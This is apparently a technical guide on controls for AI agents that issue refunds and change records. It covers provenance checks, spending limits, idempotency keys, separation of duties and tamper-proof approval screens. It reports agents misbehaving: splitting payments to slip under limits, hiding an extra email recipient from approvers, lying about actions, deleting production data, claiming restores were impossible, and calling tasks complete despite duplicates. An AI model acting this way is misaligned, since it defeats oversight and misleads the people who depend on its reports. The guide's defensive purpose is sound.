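Some values, such as the amount of a partial refund, do not come from a list. She, Liang and Kang (2026) had a language model look for the source of each value in the user's request or in earlier results (*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*). Their check rejects a $300 transfer when the user asked for $30, but accepts $1,700 when the user owes two months' rent at $850. On simulated office tasks, it missed 18.7% of runs containing a wrong action and interrupted 13.0%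 of successful runs. A model that judged each call in a single step missed 32.4% and interrupted 31.2%.

This kind of check would catch the swapped digits, because neither the request nor the order record contains 48231. It could miss the confusion of cents and dollars, because the number 12000 appears in the order record.

A model's accuracy as a checker also depends on what it can read. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four checkers whose input left out the part of an earlier tool result that held the correct value, but still showed a wrong one. The checkers did no better than guessing at telling correct values from wrong ones. When a separate model read the full history and wrote down the expected value without seeing the agent's proposal, the same checkers could use that note to tell them apart almost perfectly. A company that uses a model for this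 job should have it work out the expected value before it sees the agent's.

### Units and limits

With typed units, an amount always includes its currency and unit, and ordinary software converts it. The refund tool accepts "12000 US cents" or "120.00 US dollars" but rejects a bare 12000. Without units, even a server-side lookup can repeat the error. A rule that the refund must not exceed the order total would compare 12000 with 12000 and approve the refund.

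The model can still attach the wrong unit and write "12000 US dollars". The gateway can then convert both amounts to the same unit and detect that the refund is 100 times the order total. For a full refund, the safest design has no amount field, because the gateway can take the total from the order.

A limit can be enforced without knowing the facts of the individual case. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Uchibeke, who works for a company that sells such controls, acknowledges that they do not prevent unintended effects from actions within the permitted range. At the retailer, confusing cents with dollars on a $4.50 mug would produce a $450 refund, which is within the $500 limit.

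An agent can also exceed a limit in small steps. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* (2026), a practical guide, describes an agent with a $1,000 limit that splits a $5,000 purchase into five smaller ones. It also warns that agents working in parallel can each check the same outdated balance and together exceed the limit. In *AGATE* (2026), the gateway updates the number of actions and the total amount before it sends the next action.

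The gateway can limit how many records a database change affects. It makes the change inside a transaction, a group of writes that take effect together or not at all, and counts the affected records before completing the transaction. A single refund should change one order, so the gateway cancels a refund that would change 3,000. This catches a command with a missing condition, but not one that changes a single wrong record. Commands that remove a whole table may not report a record count, so the company has to block those separately.

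### Dry runs

A dry run makes a change on a copy of the data, or in a transaction that the gateway then rolls back, and reports what would change. For order 48231, the report might show a refund on a desk lamp bought by another customer. A person or program still has to compare the report with what the employee wanted. A program can check that exactly one order changes and that it belongs to the customer on the ticket.

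Dry runs are most useful when a call does not name what it affects. In the replication of the Replit incident, running the tests on a copy of the database first would have shown that they wipe the table of executives.

*Gecko* checks a call earlier, by simulating the tool's response and the resulting state so that the model can revise the call before it runs. A simulation can differ from the real system. *EPISTEME* (2026) instead actually runs a coding agent's commands, in an isolated workspace without network access, and records which files each command changed. It finds most mismatches between a command's stated purpose and its effects only after the command has run, but the changes stay inside the workspace, where the harness could reverse them. The retailer can rehearse the change to its own order record this way, but not a payment made by another company.

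### Writing only if the record has not changed

The result of a lookup or dry run can be out of date by the time the write happens. A version precondition makes the write succeed only if the record is still at the version that was read:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded_cents = refunded_cents + 12000,
    version = version + 1
WHERE id = 48213
  AND version = 17
```

If a colleague has refunded the kettle in the meantime, the order is at version 18. The command then changes nothing, and the gateway stops before sending any money. The database checks the version and writes the change in one step, so no other change can come between them. Web servers, the Kubernetes system for running software and Amazon's DynamoDB database offer similar conditional writes.

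The gateway should store the number 17 itself when it shows the order to the agent, because models sometimes miscopy version numbers.

Versions also change for harmless reasons, such as a colleague adding a note to the order. In scripted tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of writes after changes that did not matter. A condition on the relevant facts blocked none of them and let through no unsafe write that it covered. For the refund, the last line of the command would become:

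```
  AND refunded_cents + 12000 <= paid_cents
```

This version allows the refund after a harmless note and blocks it after a full refund. It protects only against changes its author thought of. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, including an approval that expired after the agent read the record, and the check on facts missed all five. The version check stopped three but missed the other two, because those changes were in a different table and left the record's version number the same. *S-Bus* (2026) identifies the same weakness when an agent reads one record and writes to another.

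One remedy is to check everything the agent read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that edit shared files. When the system rejects a write, it returns the current file and shows what changed, so the agent can plan again.

The wording of a rejection affects whether the agent retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked writes in situations where no retry was safe. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy, models retried in 48.2% of cases. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried in 1.6%. The gateway would still have to block those retries.

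### Retrying after a lost response

Suppose the gateway sends the $120.00 refund and the connection drops before the payment system replies. The refund may have gone through, or the request may never have arrived. Sending it again could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave them unpaid.

One solution is to check for the refund and retry only if it is missing. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into the software around an agent. If the check returns "unknown", the software waits and checks again. The check also tests the record's contents, because a failed operation can leave a half-finished record. For the retailer, it would need to confirm that the refund record exists and that its amount and status are right.

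Checking for an existing refund before sending another fails when the first request is still on its way. The check finds no refund, the gateway sends another, and then the first one completes. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known maximum delay. Until the first request completes, the agent cannot tell whether it is slow or lost, so an agent that retries lost requests will also retry slow ones.

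An idempotency key solves it. This is a unique label that the gateway attaches to the refund and reuses on every attempt:

```
key = saved_key(refund_task)   # created once, before the first attempt
repeat up to 5 times:
    reply = send_refund(order, amount, key)
    if reply arrived: stop
    wait
if no reply arrived: hold the refund and alert staff
```

The payment system stores the key with the result. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result and sends no more money. But it rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed, following rules that Li copied from the payment company Stripe for the experiment.

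Li tested nine models in 25,930 sessions with simulated services and introduced faults such as lost replies. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in 0.5% of sessions when the action had finished and only the reply was lost. They duplicated it in 56% of sessions when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Offering a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall.

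The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the second, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. This is a good reason for the gateway to manage the key. Staff can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because agents described the task as complete in 90% of the sessions that had one.

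In Mansoor and colleagues' design, the gateway calculates the key from the agent, the action, the action's contents and the current time period. A retry in the next period would get a new key, and two genuine refunds for identical kettles in the same period could share one. Saving a separate key for each refund task avoids both problems.

An agent might also start what looks like a new refund while the first is unresolved. Sankar and colleagues handle this by recording a reservation before sending an action. If the action may happen only once, it stays unavailable until its outcome is known.

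### Undoing a change that got through

With delayed deletion, a system hides a record immediately but destroys it only after a set period, as Railway now does for volumes deleted through its API. For other changes, the gateway can save the old values and restore them on request. An undo needs its own version precondition, because restoring last week's values could erase a correct change that a colleague made yesterday.

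Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them. They should be in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the gateway holds. At PocketOS, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* recommends timed practice restorations, because a written recovery plan may depend on access rights that nobody has. Such a test is more reliable than asking the agent whether data can be restored. According to UT Austin, the agent said after the Replit deletion that restoring the data was impossible, but the restoration worked.

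Payments are harder to undo. Li counts a double charge as an error even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. The retailer may be unable to take back a refund once it reaches the wrong person's card. It could hold refunds for an hour before sending them, though this would make every customer wait and would only help if someone noticed the mistake within that hour. An employee might spot a $12,000 refund quickly, but the retailer might not learn about the swapped digits until the kettle's owner complains a week later.

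### The two refunds, check by check

The table shows what each check does with the retailer's two errors when it works alone.

| Check | $12,000.00 on order 48213 | $120.00 on order 48231 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format, and the order exists | Passes | Passes |
| Order number came from a lookup in this task | Passes | Stops it, unless the agent also looked up 48231 |
| Order belongs to the customer on the ticket | Passes | Stops it, unless the same customer placed both orders |
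| Refund is no more than the customer paid, in the same unit | Stops it | Passes if that order cost at least $120.00 |
| $500 limit | Holds it for approval | Passes |
| Order is still at the version that was read | Passes | Passes |
| Idempotency key | Passes the first refund and blocks a repeat | Passes the first refund and blocks a repeat |
| One-hour hold before payment | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time |

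Comparing the customer and the amount with the order record stops both errors. The version check and the key address other problems, so with only those in place, either wrong refund would still go through once.

### How many errors remain

Suppose the retailer's agents make 2,000 writes a day and 0.2% of them affect the wrong record. These numbers are invented, as is a check that catches three quarters of the errors:

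2,000 × 0.002 = 4 errors a day

4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1 error a day that gets through

If every write is a refund and each refund is limited to $500, the remaining errors cost at most $500 a day on average. The limit does not reduce the number of errors. If errors occur independently, about 37% of days will have none and some will have several. But a software fault could cause hundreds of errors in one morning, so a daily cap is useful alongside the limit on each refund.

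A second check that also catches three quarters of errors would reduce the remainder to one error every four days, but only if it catches the same share of the errors that the first check misses. Two checks that rely on the customer number on the ticket will both fail when that number is wrong, so a second check is worth more if it uses a different fact.

Checks also stop some correct writes. If the retailer's check stopped 1% of the 1,996 correct writes, staff would handle about 20 false alarms a day to catch three errors. At the 13.0% interruption rate that She and colleagues measured on successful runs, there would be about 260 false alarms a day. Exact comparisons with the order record are better for routine refunds, and the retailer could keep a language-model check for unusual ones.

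### Errors that match every fact

Suppose the customer bought two identical kettles in separate orders, 48213 and 48231, and only the one in 48213 arrived broken. If the agent refunds 48231 instead, the customer and the amount are still correct, and the agent has looked up the order. Every comparison succeeds, but the retailer's records now show the wrong kettle as refunded. Partial refunds have a similar problem. If only the lid is missing, any amount up to $120.00 matches the order, and the correct amount depends on what the employee and the customer agreed.

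Sometimes a request has more than one meaning. For example, a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request could want the agent to pay it, decline it or ask someone about it. One method has a language model list the actions that would fit the request, without showing it the one the agent chose. If more than one fits, the software stops the call so that the agent can ask the user.

The test included 148 runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly because the request lacked necessary information. The method missed 2.1% of these runs, while a model that judged each call in one step missed 44.3%. The method did not interrupt significantly more of the correct runs, but there were only 34 of those. The benchmark's requests were also chosen because they lacked information, and a request can be ambiguous without looking it, as when an employee writes "refund the kettle" without knowing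 that the customer bought two.

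## When the person who asks also authorises the action

Before sending the kettle refund, the agent could show the employee the refund details and wait for a click. This is a good check on the agent because the employee knows which customer complained and can notice if the agent has picked order 48231 instead of 48213.

The same click cannot authorise a $900 refund on the employee's own order. The employee would click whether or not they were entitled to the money, so the click is not evidence that they are.

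A large refund needs the employee who requested it to confirm the details and someone else to authorise the payment. The approver can judge whether a $900 refund is justified, but may not know which of two identical kettles arrived broken, so their approval doesn't replace the employee's confirmation.

### The origin of separation of duties

Businesses divided sensitive work between people long before they had computers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included a version of this idea, called separation of privilege, among eight design principles for secure systems and credited it to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give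 the correct command.

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs and organisations to hold keys as well as people, so requiring two keys does not guarantee that two people are involved. David Clark and David Wilson focused on people in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. They argued that businesses worry mainly about fraud and error, while armed forces worry mainly about secrecy. They proposed splitting each transaction into steps done by different people. In purchasing, for example, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and another authorises the payment. An employee who invents a purchase then can't get it paid for without help.

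The retailer needs a rule that nobody may both request and approve the same refund, which security researchers call dynamic separation of duty. It can't divide its staff into requesters and approvers, because a supervisor may need to request a refund for one customer and approve a colleague's refund for another. Nash and Poland gave an example from commercial practice and showed that a company could enforce such a rule efficiently, although the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not do so alone.

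### The confused deputy

Separation of duties applies when a requester needs someone else's agreement. A different problem arises when the agent has rights that the requester lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

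Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own right to the system directory and the user's right to the user's files, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy proposed that the user supply a capability instead of a file name. A capability identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without rights to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to supply.

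The retailer could recreate this problem by letting its finance staff use the same agent, which would then need the right to pay suppliers. If a support employee asks the agent to pay an invoice and the gateway checks only the agent's rights, the payment goes through. The employee does not have to trick the model, because paying invoices is one of the agent's normal tasks.

*AI Agents Security*, a blog post about agents in business software, proposes giving an agent exactly the rights of the person using it. If a customer persuades a shop's agent to fetch a neighbour's orders, the request then fails because the customer has no right to those orders. A commenter on the post noted that this gives less protection when the user is an insider, such as a bank representative or a developer with production access. The retailer's support staff are also insiders. Issuing refunds is their job, so limiting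 the agent to their rights does not settle who should authorise the $900 refund.

### How an agent makes self-authorisation easier

In a conventional refund system, a request above the limit waits until someone with the approver role logs in and approves it. An agent can weaken this control without anyone deciding to remove it.

One weakness is the "confirm" button in the requester's own chat. The gateway should instead send the request directly to the approver and accept an answer only from the approver's own login. The agent can wait for the decision but should not be the one to pass it to the gateway.

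The requester can also write that a manager has already agreed. This may well be true, since managers often agree by phone, but neither the model nor the gateway can verify a claim made in a prompt. If the manager did agree, asking them to record the decision adds little work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reports that one model took a request as authorisation even without such a claim, and warns that separation of duties becomes self-approval when agents can approve one another.

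When an agent has its own account, it can be harder to detect that the same person requested and approved a change. *When the Agent Writes the Migration, Who Approves It?* (Tianzhou, 2026) describes how Bytebase, which sells software for managing database changes, gives each agent a service account (an account for a program). The agent files its proposed changes under that account, and a change to a production financial table goes to a database administrator for approval. If that administrator had also asked the agent for the change, a check that compares the filing and approving accounts would miss the self-approval, because the accounts differ.

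The usual formal rule has the same gap unless the system records the right author. *ContextNest (2026)*, a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, requires that the principal who publishes a version differ from its author. The system enforces this in the API that changes a document's status, so nobody can bypass it by modifying the user interface. But if the recorded author is an agent, the person who instructed it can publish the version without breaking the rule. Bytebase records both the agent and the human it acted for, which is what a gateway needs to detect this.

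### GitHub's rule for its coding agent

GitHub, a code hosting and review service, faces this problem with its coding agent, Copilot. When a developer assigns Copilot a task, it writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. Many projects require someone other than the author to approve each pull request. Because Copilot is the author, the developer who assigned the task could give that approval unless another rule prevented it.

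GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that when a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. During the agent's public preview, GitHub prevented developers from approving pull requests they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. Under the newer wording, they can approve these pull requests without the approval being counted. This is sensible because they can still record that the code does what they wanted.

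The rule does not cover every way of influencing a change. A colleague reviewing the pull request can ask Copilot for further edits, and Copilot will make them. That colleague has then helped decide what the code does, so on a strict project someone else would approve the result.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's code review give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. It is unclear from the announcements whether Copilot's approval can count on code that Copilot wrote. If it can, and the project requires only one approval, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and merge it without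 another person reviewing it.

An administrator may reasonably decide that some changes, such as corrections to documentation, do not need a second person's approval. Letting Copilot approve changes to those files has much the same effect. Copilot may find bugs, but its approval does not provide separation of duties, so the project's records should list it as an exemption from that rule.

### Stating the rules exactly

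An agent's effective authority is the overlap of three sets of permitted actions:

```
E = R ∩ G ∩ T

R = actions the requester may ask for
G = actions the agent may perform
T = actions the task covers
```

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in all three sets. In the supplier example, the payment is in G but not in R, so the gateway refuses it. A refund on a different customer's order might be in both R and G, but it is outside T if the task concerns one support ticket.

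Silverlock calculates this overlap when a task starts, then applies any rules the data owner has set. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends the overlap to agents that pass work to other agents. The last agent in the chain has only the rights held at every link, so passing work on can reduce authority but never increase it.

Tallam's version uses the rights that each party had when it passed the task on, until those rights expire. An employee who loses permission at noon to issue refunds could therefore keep issuing them through an agent that started at 11:55. The retailer can prevent this by checking the employee's current rights before each refund.

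An approval does not enlarge E. In Silverlock's design, a person can release only an action already within the task's limits. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) reaches the same result by applying the strictest decision, so a reviewer cannot release an action that the agent lacks authority to perform. If the retailer writes its $500 limit into R, nobody can approve a $900 refund, because it is outside E. R should instead include refunds up to, say, $2,000, with a separate condition that any refund above $500 needs an approver.

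The approver must be a different human from everyone behind the request. B(x) is the set of people behind x:

```
B(x) = {x}                      if x is a person
B(x) = B(y1) ∪ B(y2) ∪ ...      if x is an agent or account, and
                                y1, y2, ... started or instructed it

An approval by person p counts only if
    p may approve this action, and
    p is not in B(request)
```

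If an employee instructs a support agent, which instructs a payments agent, the request traces back through both agents to the employee. A scheduled task traces back to the person who set up the schedule. If the trace does not reach a person, the gateway can't tell whether an approver is independent of the requester, so it should hold the action. Tallam requires a cryptographic signature on each link in the chain so that removed or altered links can be detected.

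### Applying the rules to the $900 refund

The employee is allowed to request a refund of this size, the agent is allowed to issue it, and the support task covers the order. The refund is therefore within E, and the only remaining question is who may approve it. The table compares two gateways. One checks whether the approval comes from an account other than the agent's, and the other traces the request and the approval to the people who made them.

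| Source of the approval | Comparing accounts | Tracing people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which marks its own call as approved | Rejects | Rejects |
| The employee, under their own login | Accepts | Rejects |
| A second agent that the employee started | Accepts | Rejects |
| The employee, under a second login as weekend supervisor | Accepts | Rejects, if the retailer has linked both logins to the employee |
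| A colleague with the approver role | Accepts | Accepts |

The colleague still has to look at the request properly, and their approval has to apply to this exact refund.

The rules need one addition for refunds to staff. Suppose a supervisor asks a junior colleague in person to request a $900 refund on the supervisor's own purchase, and then approves it. The gateway records the colleague's request and the supervisor's approval, but not their conversation. To prevent this, the retailer can bar employees from approving refunds they would receive, even if someone else requested them. The gateway then needs a list that links employees to their customer accounts.

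### Split requests

An employee who expects an approver to refuse $900 could ask for two refunds of $450. Each is below the limit. The standard reply is to apply the limit to a running total, and it matters what the gateway adds up. A total for each session starts again when the employee opens a new chat, and a total for each agent misses refunds sent through a different one. For refunds, the order is a better choice:

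already refunded on the order + new refund > $500 → hold for approval

0 + 450 = 450, so the first refund goes through

450 + 450 = 900, so the gateway holds the second

This also works if two employees each request $450, or if one employee waits a month between requests. It does not catch an employee who spreads refunds over several orders, so the retailer also needs limits on total refunds for each employee and each customer. Some honest requests will exceed these limits and wait for an approver.

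Tianzhou warns that the agent might split the request without being asked, trying two smaller refunds after the gateway blocks one for $900. It might also offer $900 in store credit if the approval rule covers only the refund tool. Tallam calls this approval evasion and recommends requiring approval for the underlying power instead of one named action. At the retailer, the rule would cover any transfer of value to a customer, including refunds, credit and gift cards.

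### Second accounts

Tracing people works only if the retailer knows who uses each account. An employee may have both an ordinary login and a supervisor login, or a test account that nobody removed. Some accounts also have several users. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several people use. The retailer cannot tell from such an account which user approved a refund.

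The usual remedy is to link every login to one person in the staff records and let only personal logins approve. The retailer must also update those links when people change jobs. Linking doesn't help if an employee borrows a colleague's password or unlocked computer, because the login is still linked to the colleague. Asking approvers to prove their identity again for each large refund makes borrowing harder, though a willing colleague can still help.

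### Collusion

Two employees who agree to approve each other's refunds satisfy the rules. Clark and Wilson accepted that separation of duties fails when people collude, and suggested choosing the participants at random. If only one of the retailer's ten approvers would help an employee commit fraud, an employee who can choose the approver will succeed, but having the gateway choose at random reduces the chance of success to 10%.

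The employee might resubmit a rejected request until it reaches the right person. After seven independent attempts, the chance of reaching the accomplice at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

The gateway should therefore return a repeated request to the approver who rejected it, or show the next approver the earlier rejection. Because approvers are chosen at random, a dishonest request will also usually reach an honest colleague, who may report it. A small team may have only two approvers, so the retailer would have to rely more on later checks, such as looking for pairs of employees who approve an unusual number of each other's requests.

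Collusion is still harder than self-authorisation because the employee has to find an accomplice and tell them the plan. Both may lose their jobs if someone discovers it.

### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for approval does more damage than acting alone. If a faulty script is sending wrong refunds at 3 a.m. and the approver is asleep, the engineer on duty should be able to stop it. For emergencies like this, companies often provide "break-glass" access, which lets one person take certain actions immediately. The system alerts other staff, and a second person reviews the action afterwards.

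The engineer should have to give a reason before getting break-glass access. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a requirement a prescript, a rule someone must follow before gaining access, and thought it discourages abuse by leaving room to judge whether the access is necessary. They were less confident about relying on records instead of prevention, since a clever attacker can alter the records too. Break-glass logs should therefore be stored where the person using the access can't edit them.

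Emergency access can also be limited to actions that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as pausing all refunds. A single $900 refund can nearly always wait until morning. The engineer should turn on emergency access through their own login, because an agent that could declare an emergency could exempt itself from the approval rule.

### Teams of one

A person who runs a business alone has nobody else to ask for approval, so a strict approval rule would stop them from working. On GitHub, for example, a sole developer whose project requires approvals cannot give the required approval for Copilot's pull request. *ContextNest* offers an "ungoverned" mode for this situation, in which one author can write and publish in a single step.

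If the owner is the only person with a stake in the money, they are entitled to authorise their own refunds, and separation of duties adds little protection. The owner still needs protection from the agent's errors, and their own confirmation is a suitable safeguard. A second model can also check for mistakes. A delay before large payments could give the owner time to reconsider and to notice a request they did not make.

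But if the owner handles other people's money, such as client deposits, an outside accountant could approve large transfers. If that isn't practical, the business should tell its clients that one person controls the account, because a second login or a second agent would only give the appearance of independent approval.

### Agents shared by people with different permissions

The overlap rule assumes that each task has one requester, but many companies put an agent in a team channel, where several people give it instructions and read its replies. Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem, and in August 2026 was not comfortable claiming that anyone could solve it end to end.

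In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and Bob then asks a question about it. An answer based on that source would give Bob information he should not have. The agent could use only what both may see, but it would then be less useful to Alice. Saved answers are another possible leak, because the agent may later give Bob an answer it prepared for Alice.

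Under the formula, the cautious solution quickly becomes restrictive as users are added. R is the overlap of all their rights, so each new user can only reduce what the agent may do. If a temporary worker without permission to issue refunds joins the retailer's support channel, the agent can no longer issue refunds for anyone there.

Approvals become difficult too when several people shape a request. Suppose Bob proposes a $900 refund in the channel and Alice corrects the order number. Both messages shaped the request, so Alice counts as a requester and cannot approve it, even if she is the only approver on duty. Treating only the last person to write as the requester would be worse, because Bob could describe the refund, wait for a colleague to reply "go ahead", and then approve it as though the colleague had made the request.

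The model is not a reliable substitute for these rules. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with several users at once. The model interfaces had only one role for all users, so the researchers put everyone's messages into that role with names attached. The models therefore received each speaker's identity as ordinary text.

In one test, the model controlled access to sensitive information such as a salary database. A human resources director was entitled to the data and an engineer was not, and some users falsely claimed to have authorisation. Each model received a privacy score for withholding data from people without permission and a usefulness score for helping those who had it, both out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model,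 had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9.

Privacy scores often fell as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a company that tests only the first reply would overestimate how well the model protects privacy. Conflicting instructions also caused errors. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out its instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when users agreed and 86.8% when they disagreed.

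Another language model played the users in the access test, and the researchers decided in advance who had authority. Authority is less clearly defined in real teams, so these scores are not estimates of leaks at work. Silverlock also cites *CI-Work (2026)*, which found privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% in simulated company workflows. Together, the results support the advice of Yang, Zhu and colleagues to check authorisation outside the model.

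Researchers have proposed partial solutions. *Harness-MU (2026)* gives each user a fixed profile with an authority level and has the agent write a separate reply to each person. Silverlock suggests labelling every document, tool result and saved answer with the permissions under which the agent obtained it. Software would compare those labels with the current user's rights before the data reaches the model, and again before the answer reaches the user.

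The labels are hardest to maintain inside the model's answer. A single sentence may combine Alice's revenue data with public information, and the model does not reliably track which words came from which source. Software can label the whole answer as restricted, but then Bob can't see the public part either. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that handles every step.

Until one exists, the retailer can keep a separate context for each person or limit the agent to the rights everyone shares. For refunds, it could let staff discuss a case in the channel but require one named employee to start the refund as a new task, so that the gateway can identify whose rights apply. If Alice only took part in the discussion, the employee should re-enter and check the details so that Alice can still act as an independent approver.

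## What an approver must see, and what an approval must cover

The colleague who reviews the employee's $900 refund is entitled to approve it and took no part in the request. Their independence protects the retailer only if they see the refund that the gateway will send to the payment system, and nothing changes after they approve it. If the screen shows the wrong order, or someone later changes the destination, the approval releases a payment the colleague never saw.

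### What the approval screen should show

The easiest approval screen to build shows the agent's own description of the action, which can leave out something a compromised agent has added. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden second recipient but mentions only the boss in its description. When the gateway built the screen from the tool call instead, both recipients appeared at the top. In a test with 15 language models acting as approvers, all 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's version.

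Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen. They refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the gateway's screen, mostly because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. No people took part, so these figures do not measure how often a human approver would notice an attack.

The retailer's gateway should therefore build the screen from the call and the company's own records. Suppose the $900 refund is for an espresso machine on order 51907:

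| On the screen | For this refund | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | The tool call |
| Order | 51907, one espresso machine | Order database |
| Amount | $900.00 of $900.00 paid, nothing refunded so far | The tool call and the payment records |
| Destination | The card that paid, ending 4417 | Payment system |
| Requester | The employee's name, acting through the support agent | Login session |
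| Recipient | The requester's own customer account | Staff records |
| Reason for approval | Above the $500 limit | Company policy |
| Can staff undo it? | Not once the money reaches the card | Settings for the refund tool |
| Expires | 15:30, half an hour after the request | Gateway |

The agent might not mention that the requester is also the recipient, and the colleague might not recognise the customer account. The refund could still be correct, but the colleague now has a reason to check that the machine was returned. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone, because actions of the same type can carry different risks.

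Text supplied by the agent can mislead the approver even when the gateway builds the approval screen. A very long value can push the important part out of view, and some characters are invisible. The gateway should flag both and show any labels the agent chose separately from its own.

The approval screen should show the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as unverified, or leave it out. In simulations where the agent lied about its action and the simulated approver compared the screen with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% of the time with the gateway's screen. When the approver was programmed to believe the agent's explanation, the gateway's screen did not reduce the attack success rate until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate from 54% to 5%.

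Many products show much less than this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script will do.

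### How the screen affects people's decisions

Sometimes an approver can see the exact details of an action and still miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send invoice totals to an auditor, but not the underlying data. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so an approver can spot the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

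The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
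| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding facts reduced unsafe approvals, but decisions took more than twice as long. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. It did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests overall.

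The retailer can show the approver what the order's refund total will be after the payment, so that they can recognise a refund split across several requests.

### Tying the approval to one refund

A good approval screen does not help if the refund can change after the colleague approves it. European rules for online payments address this with a requirement called dynamic linking, set out in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both.

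Approval binding extends this idea to every detail of an agent's action. It relies on a digest, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the text of a request. Changing any character changes the digest.

1. The gateway fills in every detail of the refund, including any default values, and saves the finished request where the agent cannot change it.
2. It writes the request in a fixed format and calculates the digest.
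3. It builds the approval screen from the saved request. The colleague approves through their own login, and the gateway stores the approval with the digest.
4. Just before sending the refund, the gateway calculates the digest of the request it is about to send and compares it with the approved one.
5. If they match and the approval has not expired, the gateway marks the approval as used and sends the refund.
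6. If the approval expires first, the employee has to ask again.

For the espresso machine, the record might look like this, with an invented and shortened digest:

```
approval:     A-604
action:       refund
order:        51907
amount:       900.00 USD
destination:  card ending 4417
requester:    employee 2231, through the support agent
expires:      15:30
digest:       7c41...e9b2
```

Suppose someone changes the destination after the colleague approves:

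```
card ending 4417   digest 7c41...e9b2   matches the approval
card ending 8820   digest 03fa...5d17   does not match, so no refund
```

The gateway would also refuse if the amount changed to $90. A smaller refund might be harmless, but the colleague did not approve it. The saved request needs the payment system's full reference for the card, because two cards can end in the same four digits.

The fixed format prevents needless refusals. If one program writes a refund amount as 900.00 and another writes it as 900, the digests differ, and the mismatch blocks a legitimate action, though it does not release a wrong one. Kodathala and colleagues found a problem of this kind in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where three of five sample decimal numbers would give a different digest in a checking program written in another language.

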